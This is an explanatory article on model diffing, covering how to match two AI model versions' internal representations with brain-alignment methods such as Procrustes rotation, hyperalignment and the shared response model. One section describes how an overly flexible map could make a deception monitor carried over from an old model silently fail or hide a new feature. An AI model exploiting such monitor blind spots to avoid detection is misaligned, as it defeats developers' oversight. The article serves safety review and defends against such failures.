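# Matching the internal representations of different model versions with methods from brain comparison

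## What it means to match two versions of a model

Matching two versions of an AI model means finding which parts of their internal activity play the same role. The main reason to do this is safety review. Developers usually check a new model by testing its behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard evaluations cover only the capabilities and dispositions their designers had in mind, so they can miss unexpected shifts between versions. Model diffing, the comparison of two related models' internal representations, is one attempt to catch such shifts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likens auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for security flaws, and diffing to reviewing only the 50 lines that changed in an update.

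A code diff works because both files are text in the same language, so a tool can line up the unchanged passages. Two neural networks often lack a shared internal format that would let a tool match their parts this way. Neuroscientists faced this problem first, when comparing the brains of different people, and some of the methods for comparing models come from their work.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

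A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and puts out another list, called the activation. An activation has one number per unit, or neuron, so in a large model it can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a researcher runs N inputs through a layer with D units and stacks the activations, the result is a table with N rows and D columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, defines a model's representation at a layer as this table. Most of the matching problem is that two models given the same inputs produce tables whose rows correspond but whose columns may not.

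A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, for example that the text is in French or that the user is asking for something dangerous. Many units respond to several unrelated things, so a single unit often does not correspond to one feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, defines a feature broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. Researchers usually make the narrower assumption that a feature is a direction in this space. Projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. With the direction (1, 0), an activation of (2, 0) gives a strength of 2, and (0, 1) gives 0. Some concepts do not fit this assumption, which the survey treats as a useful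 approximation, but most methods for matching models rely on it.

Models also seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which means that the directions cannot all stand at right angles and nobody can read them off the units. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary $D$. An encoder turns $h$ into a code $z$, which is much longer than $h$ but consists mostly of zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $Dz$. In its basic form, training minimises

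$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the sizes of the code's entries, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Each entry of the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers hope it captures one feature. They guess which feature by reading the texts that activate the latent most.

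Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their latents. This makes SAEs harder to use for matching models, because two SAEs can differ even when the model has not changed.

Whether individual units are meaningful also depends on where they are in the model. Inside an MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each token position on its own), a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which makes individual units meaningful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. The residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, has no such function, so features there may lie along any direction.

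### A fine-tuned copy and a new successor

"A new version" can mean two things. One is a fine-tuned copy, which the developer makes by further training the old model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), for instance to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Unit 317 of the copy started out as unit 317 of the original, so a researcher can subtract one activation from the other and expect the difference to be meaningful, though not with complete confidence. Barez and colleagues warn that some feature directions can rotate during fine-tuning, and that an SAE trained at one point in a training run works less well at another.

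The other is a successor, which the developer trains from scratch. Its weights start as random numbers, typically drawn from a distribution that is the same in every direction. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains that, with such a start, rotating the activations by a fixed amount before training would not change the range of likely training runs. The direction in which a given feature points therefore depends on the random seed. Real networks depart somewhat from this ideal, since a few individual units sometimes carry unusually large activations. A successor may also have wider or narrower layers than the old model, in which case subtraction is undefined.

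Model diffing research has mostly addressed the easier case of comparing a base model with its own fine-tune. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) note this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* and add that new releases often have new architectures.

Subtraction can make two models look very different even when their activations differ only by a rotation. Suppose two models have two units each and receive the same two inputs. Model A sends the inputs to (2, 0) and (0, 1), and model B sends them to (0, 2) and (-1, 0). Subtracting B from A leaves (2, -2) for one input and (1, 1) for the other, and the squares add up to 8 + 2 = 10. A model that output only zeros would differ from A by just 5. Yet B's activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees, so they have the same lengths and are still at right angles to each other.

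The same problem arises with features. Suppose that (1, 0) is the direction of some feature in A, and that the first input has this feature at strength 2. In B, the feature still has strength 2 for that input, but its direction is (0, 1). Projecting B's activation onto (1, 0) therefore gives 0, and someone who does this may well conclude, wrongly, that the feature is gone.

### What a map may do

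To fix the comparison, a researcher looks for a map from A's activations to B's. Methods differ greatly in which maps they allow, and this choice affects how well two models appear to match. For example, a model C unrelated to A might send the two inputs to (1, 0) and (4, 1), which are only about 14 degrees apart. The table lists the kinds of map from strictest to loosest, with the squared difference that remains under the best map of each kind.

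| Kind of map | What it may do | What it keeps | Left over, A to B | Left over, A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Everything | 10 | 17 |
| Permutation | Reorder the units | Distances, angles, and the units themselves | 4 | 15 |
| Orthogonal | Rotate and reflect | Distances and angles | 0 | 13 |
| General linear | Also stretch and shear | In general, neither distances nor angles | 0 | 0 |
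| Nonlinear | Bend the space as well | Very little | 0 | 0 |

Reordering units brings B closer to A but is too strict to show that the two are the same. An orthogonal map makes B match A exactly and still leaves C well apart. Procrustes alignment finds this rotation from the paired points. If the map can also stretch and shear, C fits A as perfectly as B does, so a looser map finds more matches, including more false ones.

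The zero for C does not depend on the particular numbers chosen, because with two units and two inputs, a linear map can carry A's points to any two places. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that if a similarity score ignores invertible linear maps, and a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, the score is the same for every representation of full rank. This problem is easy to avoid in language models by using many more token positions than the layer has units.

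More data does not settle whether linear maps are the right ones, though. The argument for them, which Klabunde and colleagues trace to Raghu and colleagues, is that the next layer's weights can undo a stretch in a layer's activations, so networks that differ only by such a stretch can compute the same thing and need not count as different. Kornblith and colleagues answer that training is sensitive to scale, and that networks from different random starts tend to agree on the directions along which their activations vary most. A score that ignores stretching gives the same mark to two networks that agree only in those directions and to two that agree only in those along which activations vary least. That seems a good reason to try rotations first and to ask for extra evidence before accepting a match that needs a more flexible map.

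A flexible enough nonlinear map can make a network appear to match an algorithm it has not learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied maps between a network and a hand-written algorithm, but the same problem applies to maps between two networks. Their task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another, where the correct next word is the receiver's name. They used the map to transfer part of the network's internal state from one sentence into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. With a large enough nonlinear map, agreement was near perfect at every stage of training of a 410-million-parameter model, even when its weights were still random, although the model only began to learn the task around training step 3000. The untrained network could not do the task, so the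 map must have supplied the ability. Orthogonal maps came close to perfect agreement only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, some nonlinear map connects any network to any algorithm. They see no principled way to choose a level of flexibility between too rigid and able to fit everything.

### Scores, maps and lists of paired features

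Methods for comparing models deliver one of three products, and people often take one for another.

A similarity score is a single number for how alike two representations are. In the toy example, the two inputs are √5 apart in both A and B, so a score based on distances between inputs is perfect. That score is correct, but it doesn't help someone who has a feature direction from A and wants to find the corresponding direction in B. They need a map between the whole spaces, which takes (1, 0) in A to (0, 1) in B. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, distinguish "measuring" alignment from "bridging" two spaces. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) similarly divides existing measures into those that learn explicit mappings and those that compare tables of similarities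 between inputs.

Matching can also produce a list of paired features, which might pair latent 12 of one model's dictionary with latent 4,051 of the other's and mark a third latent as having no partner. Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, produce such a list by learning one dictionary for both models at once. This kind of result is the closest to what a reviewer wants from a diff, but it also has the most ways to go wrong, because it is subject to the faults of both the dictionary and the matching.

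A good result on one kind of match does not guarantee a good result on another. Two models can score as very similar overall while one contains a small, dangerous feature that the other lacks. A score is also hard to interpret after a researcher has tuned a map to make two networks agree, as DuPre and Poline (2019) note in *An overview of functional alignment in artificial and biological neural networks*. None of the three kinds of match can replace testing behaviour because, as Klabunde and colleagues stress, representations that look similar can still produce different outputs.

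### Spurious matches and spurious differences

A spurious match is a correspondence that a method reports between unrelated things. Suppose the old model had a direction that tracked deception, and the developer ran a monitor on it. If the map between the models is too flexible, it can match that direction to one in the new model that tracks something else, or nothing. The monitor then raises no alerts, and reviewers take this as a sign that the new model isn't being deceptive. A spurious match can also hide a change. If the method pairs a new, worrying feature with an old, harmless one, the new feature is left off the list of things to inspect.

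A spurious difference is the opposite error, where a method reports something as present in only one model although both have it. If a few thousand features merely rotated and the method lists them all as new, a developer wastes time searching thousands of entries for the 50 real changes. A false disappearance is worse, because the developer may conclude that the latest round of training removed a dangerous feature when it only changed the feature's direction. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods currently cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one that the model merely represents differently. They advise treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

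In a safety review, a false match is probably more dangerous than a false difference, because a reported difference prompts someone to investigate and a reported match does not. But restricting the map enough to eliminate false matches produces false differences, as subtraction did with A and B.

### The same film, different voxels

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels, recording one number per voxel at each moment. Voxels do not correspond one to one between people. Researchers can warp each brain to a standard anatomical template, but Muttenthaler and colleagues note that this loses information because people's brains differ in shape. According to DuPre and Poline, the same stimulus evokes misaligned responses in different people even after the best anatomical correction.

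When two people watch the same film, their brain scans form two tables in which the rows (moments of the film) correspond but the columns (voxels) do not. Two models run on the same text produce tables of the same kind, so a method that aligns brains can often align networks with hardly any change to the mathematics. Brains are easier to align in one respect, because anatomy gives a rough first guess at which voxels correspond, and there is no such guide for a successor model trained from scratch. But brain data are more limited. DuPre and Poline point out that fitting a rotation properly takes at least as many samples as there are units, and a scan rarely has that many time points, so neuroscientists have had to align one small region at a time. Researchers working with language models can get more samples by running the models on more text.

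## Hyperalignment: rotating one brain's responses onto another's

Neuroscientists can often tell from a brain scan what a person was looking at by training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort patterns into categories. Until 2011 they generally had to train a new classifier for each brain, because voxels in the same anatomical position respond to different things in different people. *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) introduced hyperalignment to address this. The researchers rotated each person's responses into a common space, then tested whether a classifier trained on other people's data could identify what that person had seen.

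Anatomical alignment works fairly well for the large features of the cortex. For example, the regions that respond more to faces than to objects lie in roughly the same place in most people. Finer distinctions, such as between a dog's face and a monkey's, seem to depend on how activity varies across voxels, and that pattern differs from person to person.

Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby (2018), in *A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome*, measured how much detail anatomical alignment loses. They described each point on the cortex by its connectivity profile, a list of correlations between its activity and that of regions all over the brain. They then correlated one person's profile at a point with the average of other people's profiles at the same point and at neighbouring points. After anatomical alignment, the correlation was only 0.005 lower for points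 3 millimetres away, so a point matched its counterpart in other brains barely better than it matched the counterpart's neighbours. After a version of hyperalignment, the correlation was 0.21 lower at the same distance. The extra detail is probably real, because in a separate set of scans the drop after hyperalignment (0.09) was close to the drop when comparing two sessions from the same person (0.10).

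### Twenty-one people and one film

Haxby and colleagues scanned 21 people while they watched the whole of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. They chose a film because it would evoke a much wider range of responses than a typical laboratory experiment. They analysed 500 voxels per hemisphere from the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps to recognise faces and objects. They took one scan every three seconds, so the data for each hemisphere of each person formed a table of 2,205 rows (time points) and 500 columns (voxels).

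The same people also took part in one of two picture experiments. Ten of them, at Princeton University, looked at still pictures of shoes, chairs, houses and the faces of men, women, monkeys and dogs. The other 11, at Dartmouth College, looked at pictures of two insect species, two bird species and two primate species.

### Solving for the best rotation

Take two people's tables, $X$ and $Y$, whose rows correspond. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix $R$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings $XR$ as close as possible to $Y$:

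$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \|XR - Y\|_F^2 .$$

The norm here is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Multiplying it out gives

$$\|XR - Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top X^\top Y),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term contains no $R$ because rotating points does not change their lengths. The best rotation is therefore the one that makes the trace as large as possible.

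The matrix $X^\top Y$ records how strongly each column of $X$ goes together with each column of $Y$. Its singular value decomposition is $X^\top Y = USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ has the singular values $s_1, s_2, \dots$ on its diagonal, none of them negative, and zeros elsewhere. A trace stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, so

$$\mathrm{tr}(R^\top U S V^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(ZS) = \sum_i s_i z_{ii}, \qquad Z = V^\top R^\top U .$$

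$Z$ is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every $z_{ii}$ equals 1, which makes $Z$ the identity matrix. Solving for $R$ gives

$$R = UV^\top .$$

Andreella, Finos and Lindquist (2022), in *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information*, credit this solution to a 1966 paper by Schönemann. The remaining squared difference is $\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\sum_i s_i$.

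The toy example from the previous section has four points. Model A sends its two inputs to (2, 0) and (0, 1), and model B sends the same inputs to (0, 2) and (-1, 0). With A's points as the rows of $X$ and B's as the rows of $Y$,

$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

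The first matrix on the right is $U$ and the last is $V^\top$, so

$$R = UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a quarter turn. It maps both of A's points exactly onto B's, and the feature direction (1, 0) in A to (0, 1) in B. By the formula, the remaining difference is 5 + 5 - 2(4 + 1) = 0.

For the unrelated model C, which sends the inputs to (1, 0) and (4, 1), the singular values also add up to 5, but C's squared lengths add up to 18. That leaves 5 + 18 - 10 = 13, as in the earlier table. The formula still returns a rotation, about 53 degrees the other way. Procrustes alignment always produces a best rotation, even for unrelated tables, so the rotation alone is not evidence of a match.

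### Building the template

With 21 people there are 210 pairs, and fitting each pair separately would give no single space in which to compare everyone. Hyperalignment instead rotates everyone to a template, which it builds from the same data in three passes:

1. Standardise each voxel's responses to have mean 0 and variance 1. Pick one person arbitrarily as the reference, rotate a second person's table onto the reference, and average the two at each time point. The average becomes the new reference. Rotate a third person onto it, average again, and continue until everyone is in.
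2. Go back to the standardised tables and rotate each one onto the reference from the first pass. The average of all 21 rotated tables is the template.
3. Rotate each person's standardised table onto the template once more, and keep the matrix $R_i$ that does this for person $i$.

Haxby and colleagues ran this separately for each hemisphere. If their description of the first pass is taken literally, each new person is weighted equally with the current reference, so the last person added contributes half of the result and the first almost nothing. The second pass weights everyone equally but starts from this uneven reference, so the order in which people were added can still affect the result. Generalized Procrustes analysis (GPA), the older method that hyperalignment adapts, repeats the rotating and averaging until the reference stops changing. A later section describes GPA on five language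 models.

The matrices $R_i$ apply to any later recording from the same voxels. They also map one person's responses onto another's, since $R_1 R_2^\top$ takes person 1's responses into the template and from there into person 2's voxels. Each dimension of the template is a weighted mixture of voxels, with different weights for each person.

Standardising each voxel is sensible for brain scans, but standardising each unit of a model could cause trouble. If one model's activations are an exact rotation of another's, rescaling each column by a different amount can destroy that relation. It seems safer to subtract each column's mean and divide each table by a single number, though a few units with very large activations may then dominate the fit.

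### Testing on the other half of the film

A rotation in 500 dimensions has 124,750 free parameters, enough to fit a lot of noise. Haxby and colleagues therefore chose the voxels and fitted the rotations on one half of the film, and tested on the other half. Rotations that captured only coincidences in the first half would not have helped with the second. *Hyperalignment*, a 2020 review by Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, requires independent test data for any assessment of the method.

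The researchers tested whether they could identify 18-second segments of the film from a person's brain responses. They rotated the person's response to a segment into the common space, then correlated it with the average response of the other people scanned at the same university to that segment and to more than 1,000 others. They counted the segment as identified only if the correct one had the highest correlation. Hyperalignment identified 70.6% of segments, compared with 32.0% for anatomical alignment and less than 1% by chance. They computed the rotation from the person's own responses to the other half of the film, but all the responses used for comparison came from other people.

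For the picture experiments, the researchers fitted the rotations on the whole film and applied them unchanged to the responses to pictures. A classifier trained on other people's responses then predicted the picture's category.

| Identified from other people's data | Chance | Anatomical alignment | Rotations fitted on the film | Classifier trained on the person's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
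| 18-second film segments | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible, as each was seen once |
| Seven face and object categories | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

Classifiers trained on other people's data did about as well as those trained on the person's own, which suggests that the rotations preserved most of the information these classifiers could use. In the face and object experiment, though, a classifier trained on other people had 441 example patterns and one trained on a single person had 49, so the extra examples may have made up for some loss in the alignment.

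The success with pictures is stronger evidence than the success with the second half of the film, which shares its actors and style with the first. To check whether the film helped only because it showed animals similar to those in the pictures, Haxby and colleagues removed every moment with a monkey, dog, insect or bird, along with the following 30 seconds, and fitted the rotations again. Accuracy on the pictures hardly changed, so rotations fitted without any dogs on screen could still align responses to dogs. Someone comparing models needs the same kind of generalization, since nobody can list in advance every feature the map will have to carry over.

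Rotations fitted on the pictures worked well within their own experiment but much worse outside it. For telling the animals apart, rotations fitted on the animal pictures reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for those fitted on the film. On film segments, rotations fitted on faces and objects reached only 17.6%, compared with 65.8% for film-based rotations in the same people. Rotations fitted on the animal pictures reached 28.3%, compared with 74.9% for film-based ones. Both picture-based results are below the 32.0% that anatomical alignment alone achieved across all 21 people, so a rotation fitted on narrow data can be worse than no rotation.

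The derivation helps explain this. Six or seven categories evoke only a few distinct patterns, so most of the singular values of $X^\top Y$ come from noise, and the rotation turns the corresponding directions more or less at random. The same problem arises with language models. A rotation fitted on a million tokens of Python code has plenty of data behind it, but may be poorly determined in directions that matter only in medical advice or in conversations about deception. Haxby and colleagues also needed about 85 minutes of the film for the best accuracy. Long texts are easy to get, so for models the main concern is variety.

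On the whole, the evidence supports starting with rotations rather than looser maps, at least for brains. *Hyperalignment* describes trying canonical correlation analysis, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it. This method did worse than rotation unless the researchers constrained the maps to be nearly orthogonal, in which case a little flexibility helped. On the *Raiders* data, Andreella and colleagues found that the best setting of a method that allows stretching was a pure rotation, so even a little flexibility didn't help. Feilong Lab's *Hyperalignment and the INT model* presents a newer variant, ridge hyperalignment, which allows scaling and shearing to capture differences in what people represent as well as where.

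### When the best rotation is not unique

The solution $R = UV^\top$ is unique only if every singular value is greater than zero. If $s_i$ is zero, $z_{ii}$ drops out of the sum, and the fit no longer determines what $R$ does in that direction.

Suppose we compare models A and B using only the first input, which A sends to (2, 0) and B to (0, 2). A quarter turn matches the two points exactly, but so does a reflection that swaps the axes. They differ on A's other direction, (0, 1), which the quarter turn sends to (-1, 0) and the reflection to (1, 0). Only the quarter turn is right for the second input, but we can't tell that from the first input alone.

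A table with $n$ rows can give at most $n$ singular values above zero, so some are always zero when there are more voxels than time points. Andreella and Finos (2020), in *Procrustes analysis for high-dimensional data*, prove that the best rotation is then not unique. They say a typical whole-brain data set has about 200,000 voxels and 200 time points, which leaves almost all of the rotation undetermined. Haxby and colleagues avoided this problem by aligning 500 voxels at a time and using well over 500 time points.

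Andreella and Finos also prove that when the template comes from the data, infinitely many solutions fit equally well, however much data there is, because applying the same extra rotation to everyone doesn't change the fit. This matters for interpreting individual axes of the template, but it doesn't affect the map between two people, because the extra rotation $Q$ cancels out: $(R_1Q)(R_2Q)^\top = R_1R_2^\top$.

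Their remedy is to favour rotations that mix nearby voxels. In the simplest version, they replace $X^\top M$, where $M$ is the template, with

$$X^\top M + kF, \qquad F_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}},$$

and take the singular value decomposition of that. Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance in the brain between voxels $i$ and $j$, and $k$ sets how much weight position gets. As $k$ grows, the solution moves toward no rotation at all, which is plain anatomical alignment. As long as the sum has full rank, meaning that none of its singular values is zero, the rotation is unique.

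Andreella, Finos and Lindquist tried this on scans of 31 people watching *Raiders*. In the ventral temporal cortex, their method identified 47.2% of film segments, compared with 28.9% for anatomical alignment. These figures are not comparable with the 70.6% above, since the people and the voxels differ. They also ran ordinary hyperalignment 100 times with the people in different orders. The accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so the order had a small effect. In two of the three brain regions they tested, the best of these runs beat the method with the spatial prior. The main advantage of the prior seems to be that it produces a reproducible map that makes anatomical sense, and it is less certain that it improves accuracy.

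Samples are plentiful for language models, since one novel supplies many times the 4,096 token positions needed for a layer with 4,096 units. Computing power is also less of a problem, because the matrix to be decomposed is only as wide as the layer, rather than 200,000 rows and columns. If a prior is still useful for aligning a fine-tuned copy with the original model, an obvious choice is to set $F$ to the identity matrix, which favours matching each unit to its counterpart in the original.

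### Differences that a common template can hide

Hyperalignment separates differences in where people's brains process something, which are captured in each person's rotation matrix, from the remaining differences, which stay in the aligned data. Studying only the aligned data ignores the differences in location, which can be real traits. *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity* describes how twins may appear to process a film more similarly than strangers do, when the strangers' brains respond in the same way but in slightly different places. Similarly, if a new model version carries out some computation two layers later than the old one did, a rotation fitted within one layer may miss the correspondence.

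A rotation loses no information, because its transpose undoes it. Information can be lost at the next step, when researchers compress the common space. Haxby and colleagues reduced their 1,000 dimensions (500 per hemisphere) to the 35 along which the group's average response varied most, and accuracy at identifying film segments fell only from 70.6% to 68.3%. But a response that only one of the 21 people has enters the average at a twenty-first of its strength, so it is likely to fall outside the 35. According to *Hyperalignment*, the 35 dimensions accounted for 58% of the variance in responses to the film. Some of the other 42% is noise, and some may be what distinguishes one person's responses from everyone else's. The shared response model, which the next section covers, makes this compression part of the fit.

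This is probably the most serious difficulty for comparing model versions, and using more text does not remove it. A reviewer is looking for features that only one version has, and such a feature could disappear from a compressed template without noticeably worsening any average score.

The choice of people for the template also matters. *Boosting hyperalignment performance with age-specific templates* (Zhang, Gobbini and colleagues, 2026) built one template from people aged 18 to 45 and another from people aged 65 to 90, then used each to predict connectivity in people it had not included. The template from a person's own age group predicted better for 98.6% of the younger participants and 94.4% of the older ones, although the average gain was small. Zhang and colleagues still advise using one common template for comparing two groups, because separate templates do not share coordinates.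 For the same reason, nobody could directly compare two model versions after aligning each to a template built only from models related to it.

After the rotation removes differences in position, the remaining differences can be informative. *Hyperalignment* reports that people differed less after alignment, but that in 82% of the small regions tested, the remaining differences were more consistent between independent recordings than they had been after anatomical alignment. Differences in fine-scale patterns also predicted general intelligence better. The remaining differences should be even easier to study in models, because a model that processes the same input twice gives nearly the same activation, so little of what remains is measurement noise. They may still include harmless stretching, which a rotation cannot undo.

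Low noise also makes the film test less useful. Two models could score almost perfectly on a test like "pick the right passage out of 1,000" while differing in many small features, so comparing models requires a stricter test than comparing brains.

### Aligning brains without a shared film

Ordinary hyperalignment works only if everyone sees the same thing at the same time, because otherwise the rows do not correspond. In connectivity hyperalignment, which Guntupalli and colleagues introduced, each row instead stands for a region elsewhere in the brain, and its entries are the correlations between that region's activity and that of each voxel to be aligned. The Procrustes step stays the same, but two people can now watch different films or lie in the scanner doing nothing. The method still assumes that the reference regions correspond across people, but these regions are large enough to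 match by anatomy.

In scans of 11 people watching a film, connectivity hyperalignment raised the average correlation between one person's connectivity profiles and everyone else's from 0.15 to 0.67. The method also filters out some noise, which could raise the correlation without improving the alignment. Guntupalli and colleagues therefore applied only the filtering to anatomically aligned data and got 0.22, so most of the gain came from the alignment.

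Connectivity and response-based alignment produced similar but not identical spaces, and each was better on the kind of data it used. The response-based version reached 0.58 on connectivity profiles but identified more film segments. In *Hybrid hyperalignment*, Busch, Slipski and colleagues (2021) tested whether there were really two different common spaces. If so, combining both kinds of data should make each kind of alignment worse. They first aligned people by their responses and computed connectivity from the aligned data. They then stacked the connectivity rows below the time points, weighted the two parts equally, and ran the alignment again. Across scans of people watching three different films, the hybrid aligned responses at least as well as the response-based method and aligned connectivity better than the connectivity-based one. This supports the idea of a single common space that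 each earlier method had estimated imperfectly. But the hybrid requires a shared film, so only the connectivity version solves the original problem.

The problem hardly arises with language models, because a researcher can run the same text through both versions whenever needed. But the rows still have to correspond, which takes some care when the two models split the text into different tokens.

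## The shared response model, applied to brains and then to forty image networks

Haxby and colleagues rotated data from 21 brains into a common space of 1,000 dimensions, then compressed that space to 35. The shared response model (SRM) fits the maps into the common space and the compression at the same time. Chen, Chen and colleagues developed it for brain scans in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model* (2015). Three years later, a group that included three of those researchers used it to compare neural networks.

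### One shared response, one map per person

Let $X_i$ hold person $i$'s responses, with a row for each voxel and a column for each time point (the previous section's tables turned on their side). SRM writes it as

$$X_i = W_i S + E_i, \qquad W_i^\top W_i = I_k .$$

$S$ is the shared response, which has $k$ rows and is the same for everyone. $W_i$ is specific to person $i$ and has $k$ columns, each a pattern over that person's voxels. The condition on the right makes these patterns orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. $E_i$ is the remainder. The researcher chooses $k$, which is usually far smaller than the number of voxels. With $k = 3$, $S$ traces a path through three-dimensional space over the course of a film, and $W_i$ maps that path, without stretching it, into the much larger space of person $i$'s voxels.

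The fit minimises the squared remainders, $\sum_i \|X_i - W_iS\|_F^2$. It starts from arbitrary maps and alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the maps fixed and set $S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i W_i^\top X_i$. This projects each of the $m$ people into $k$ dimensions and takes the average.
2. Keep $S$ fixed and refit each map, by taking the singular value decomposition $X_iS^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$ and setting $W_i = UV^\top$. This is the Procrustes solution again, now with fewer dimensions on one side.

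Neither step can increase the error, so the process settles, though not necessarily on the best solution. Adding a new data set requires only step 2, with $S$ fixed. DuPre and Poline point out that the data sets can also differ in width, which ordinary Procrustes alignment does not allow. Both properties would suit a developer who wants to add each new model version to an existing comparison.

When $k$ equals the number of voxels, SRM and hyperalignment minimise the same thing. For smaller $k$ they come apart, and a little algebra shows why:

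$$\|X_i - W_iS\|_F^2 = \|W_i^\top X_i - S\|_F^2 + \|X_i - W_iW_i^\top X_i\|_F^2 .$$

The first term on the right measures how far person $i$ is from the shared response inside the small space. The second measures the activity that the small space leaves out. Hyperalignment minimises only the first, which is harmless at full width because the second is then zero. At smaller widths, a fit can make the first term tiny by picking directions with almost no activity, where all brains look alike. When Chen and colleagues minimised only the first term on the *Raiders* scans, accuracy on new data fell as the fit improved, whereas it rose with SRM's objective.

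### Tests on four sets of scans

In the first test, 16 people watched an episode of *Sherlock*. Chen and colleagues split them at random into two groups of eight and correlated the groups' average responses in a region of 813 voxels. Anatomical alignment gave a correlation of 0.26. Blurring the scans raised it, which suggests the fine detail was misaligned across viewers. SRM with all 813 dimensions did as well as blurring by 6 millimetres, and SRM with 50 dimensions gave a correlation 33% higher than either.

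Projecting people's data into the shared space raises the correlations between them by design, as Kumar, Anderson and colleagues (2022) note in *BrainIAK*, which describes a software package that includes SRM. The *Sherlock* result is less open to this objection, because Chen and colleagues fitted each group separately on one half of the episode and measured the correlation on the other half. Still, dropping from 813 dimensions to 50 also removes noise, so the 33% reflects both better alignment and cleaner data.

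The test with film segments is more convincing. Haxby and colleagues had included everyone when they built their template. Chen and colleagues instead left one person out, fitted SRM to the rest on half of the film, and used the same half to fit a map for the missing person. They then tried to identify which 18-second segment of the other half that person was watching. SRM beat anatomical alignment, hyperalignment and two standard ways of compressing the data on all three sets of scans. They also applied maps fitted on *Raiders* to responses to still pictures, and a classifier trained on other people's responses did slightly better than one trained on the person's own.

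These results come from a probabilistic version of SRM, which estimates a separate noise level for each person so noisy scans get less weight. The plain version came second in the segment test. Neither version sets $k$ automatically, so researchers usually try several values on held-out data. For example, *Movies reveal the fine-grained organization of infant visual cortex* used 10 dimensions for infants after cross-validation on adults.

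### Ten copies of each network

*Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses SRM to test whether networks trained separately on the same images differ mainly by a rotation. Here each $X_i$ has a row for each unit of a layer and a column for each image.

The analysis begins with a proof about two networks' activations, $A$ and $B$, for the same images. The similarity matrix $A^\top A$ holds the dot product between the first network's activations for every pair of images, so it records how that network arranges the images relative to one another. The proof shows that $A^\top A = B^\top B$ if and only if $A = W_AS$ and $B = W_BS$ for some shared $S$ and some maps $W_A$ and $W_B$ with orthonormal columns.

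One direction takes a line. If $A = W_AS$, then $A^\top A = S^\top W_A^\top W_A S = S^\top S$, and the same holds for $B$. For the other direction, suppose the two similarity matrices are equal, and write their common value as $V\Sigma^2V^\top$, keeping only the eigenvalues above zero. Then set

$$S = \Sigma V^\top, \qquad W_A = AV\Sigma^{-1}, \qquad W_B = BV\Sigma^{-1}.$$

The columns of $W_A$ are orthonormal because $W_A^\top W_A = \Sigma^{-1}V^\top(A^\top A)V\Sigma^{-1} = I$, and $W_AS = AVV^\top = A$. The same holds for $B$. The paper's proof assumes distinct eigenvalues, but the result holds without that assumption.

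The toy models from the opening section fit the proposition. A and B have the same similarity matrix, with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the unrelated model C has 1 and 17 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere. For real networks, the proposition has two limits. It covers only exact equality, and because Lu and colleagues normalise each activation, a network that responded twice as strongly to certain images would count as the same.

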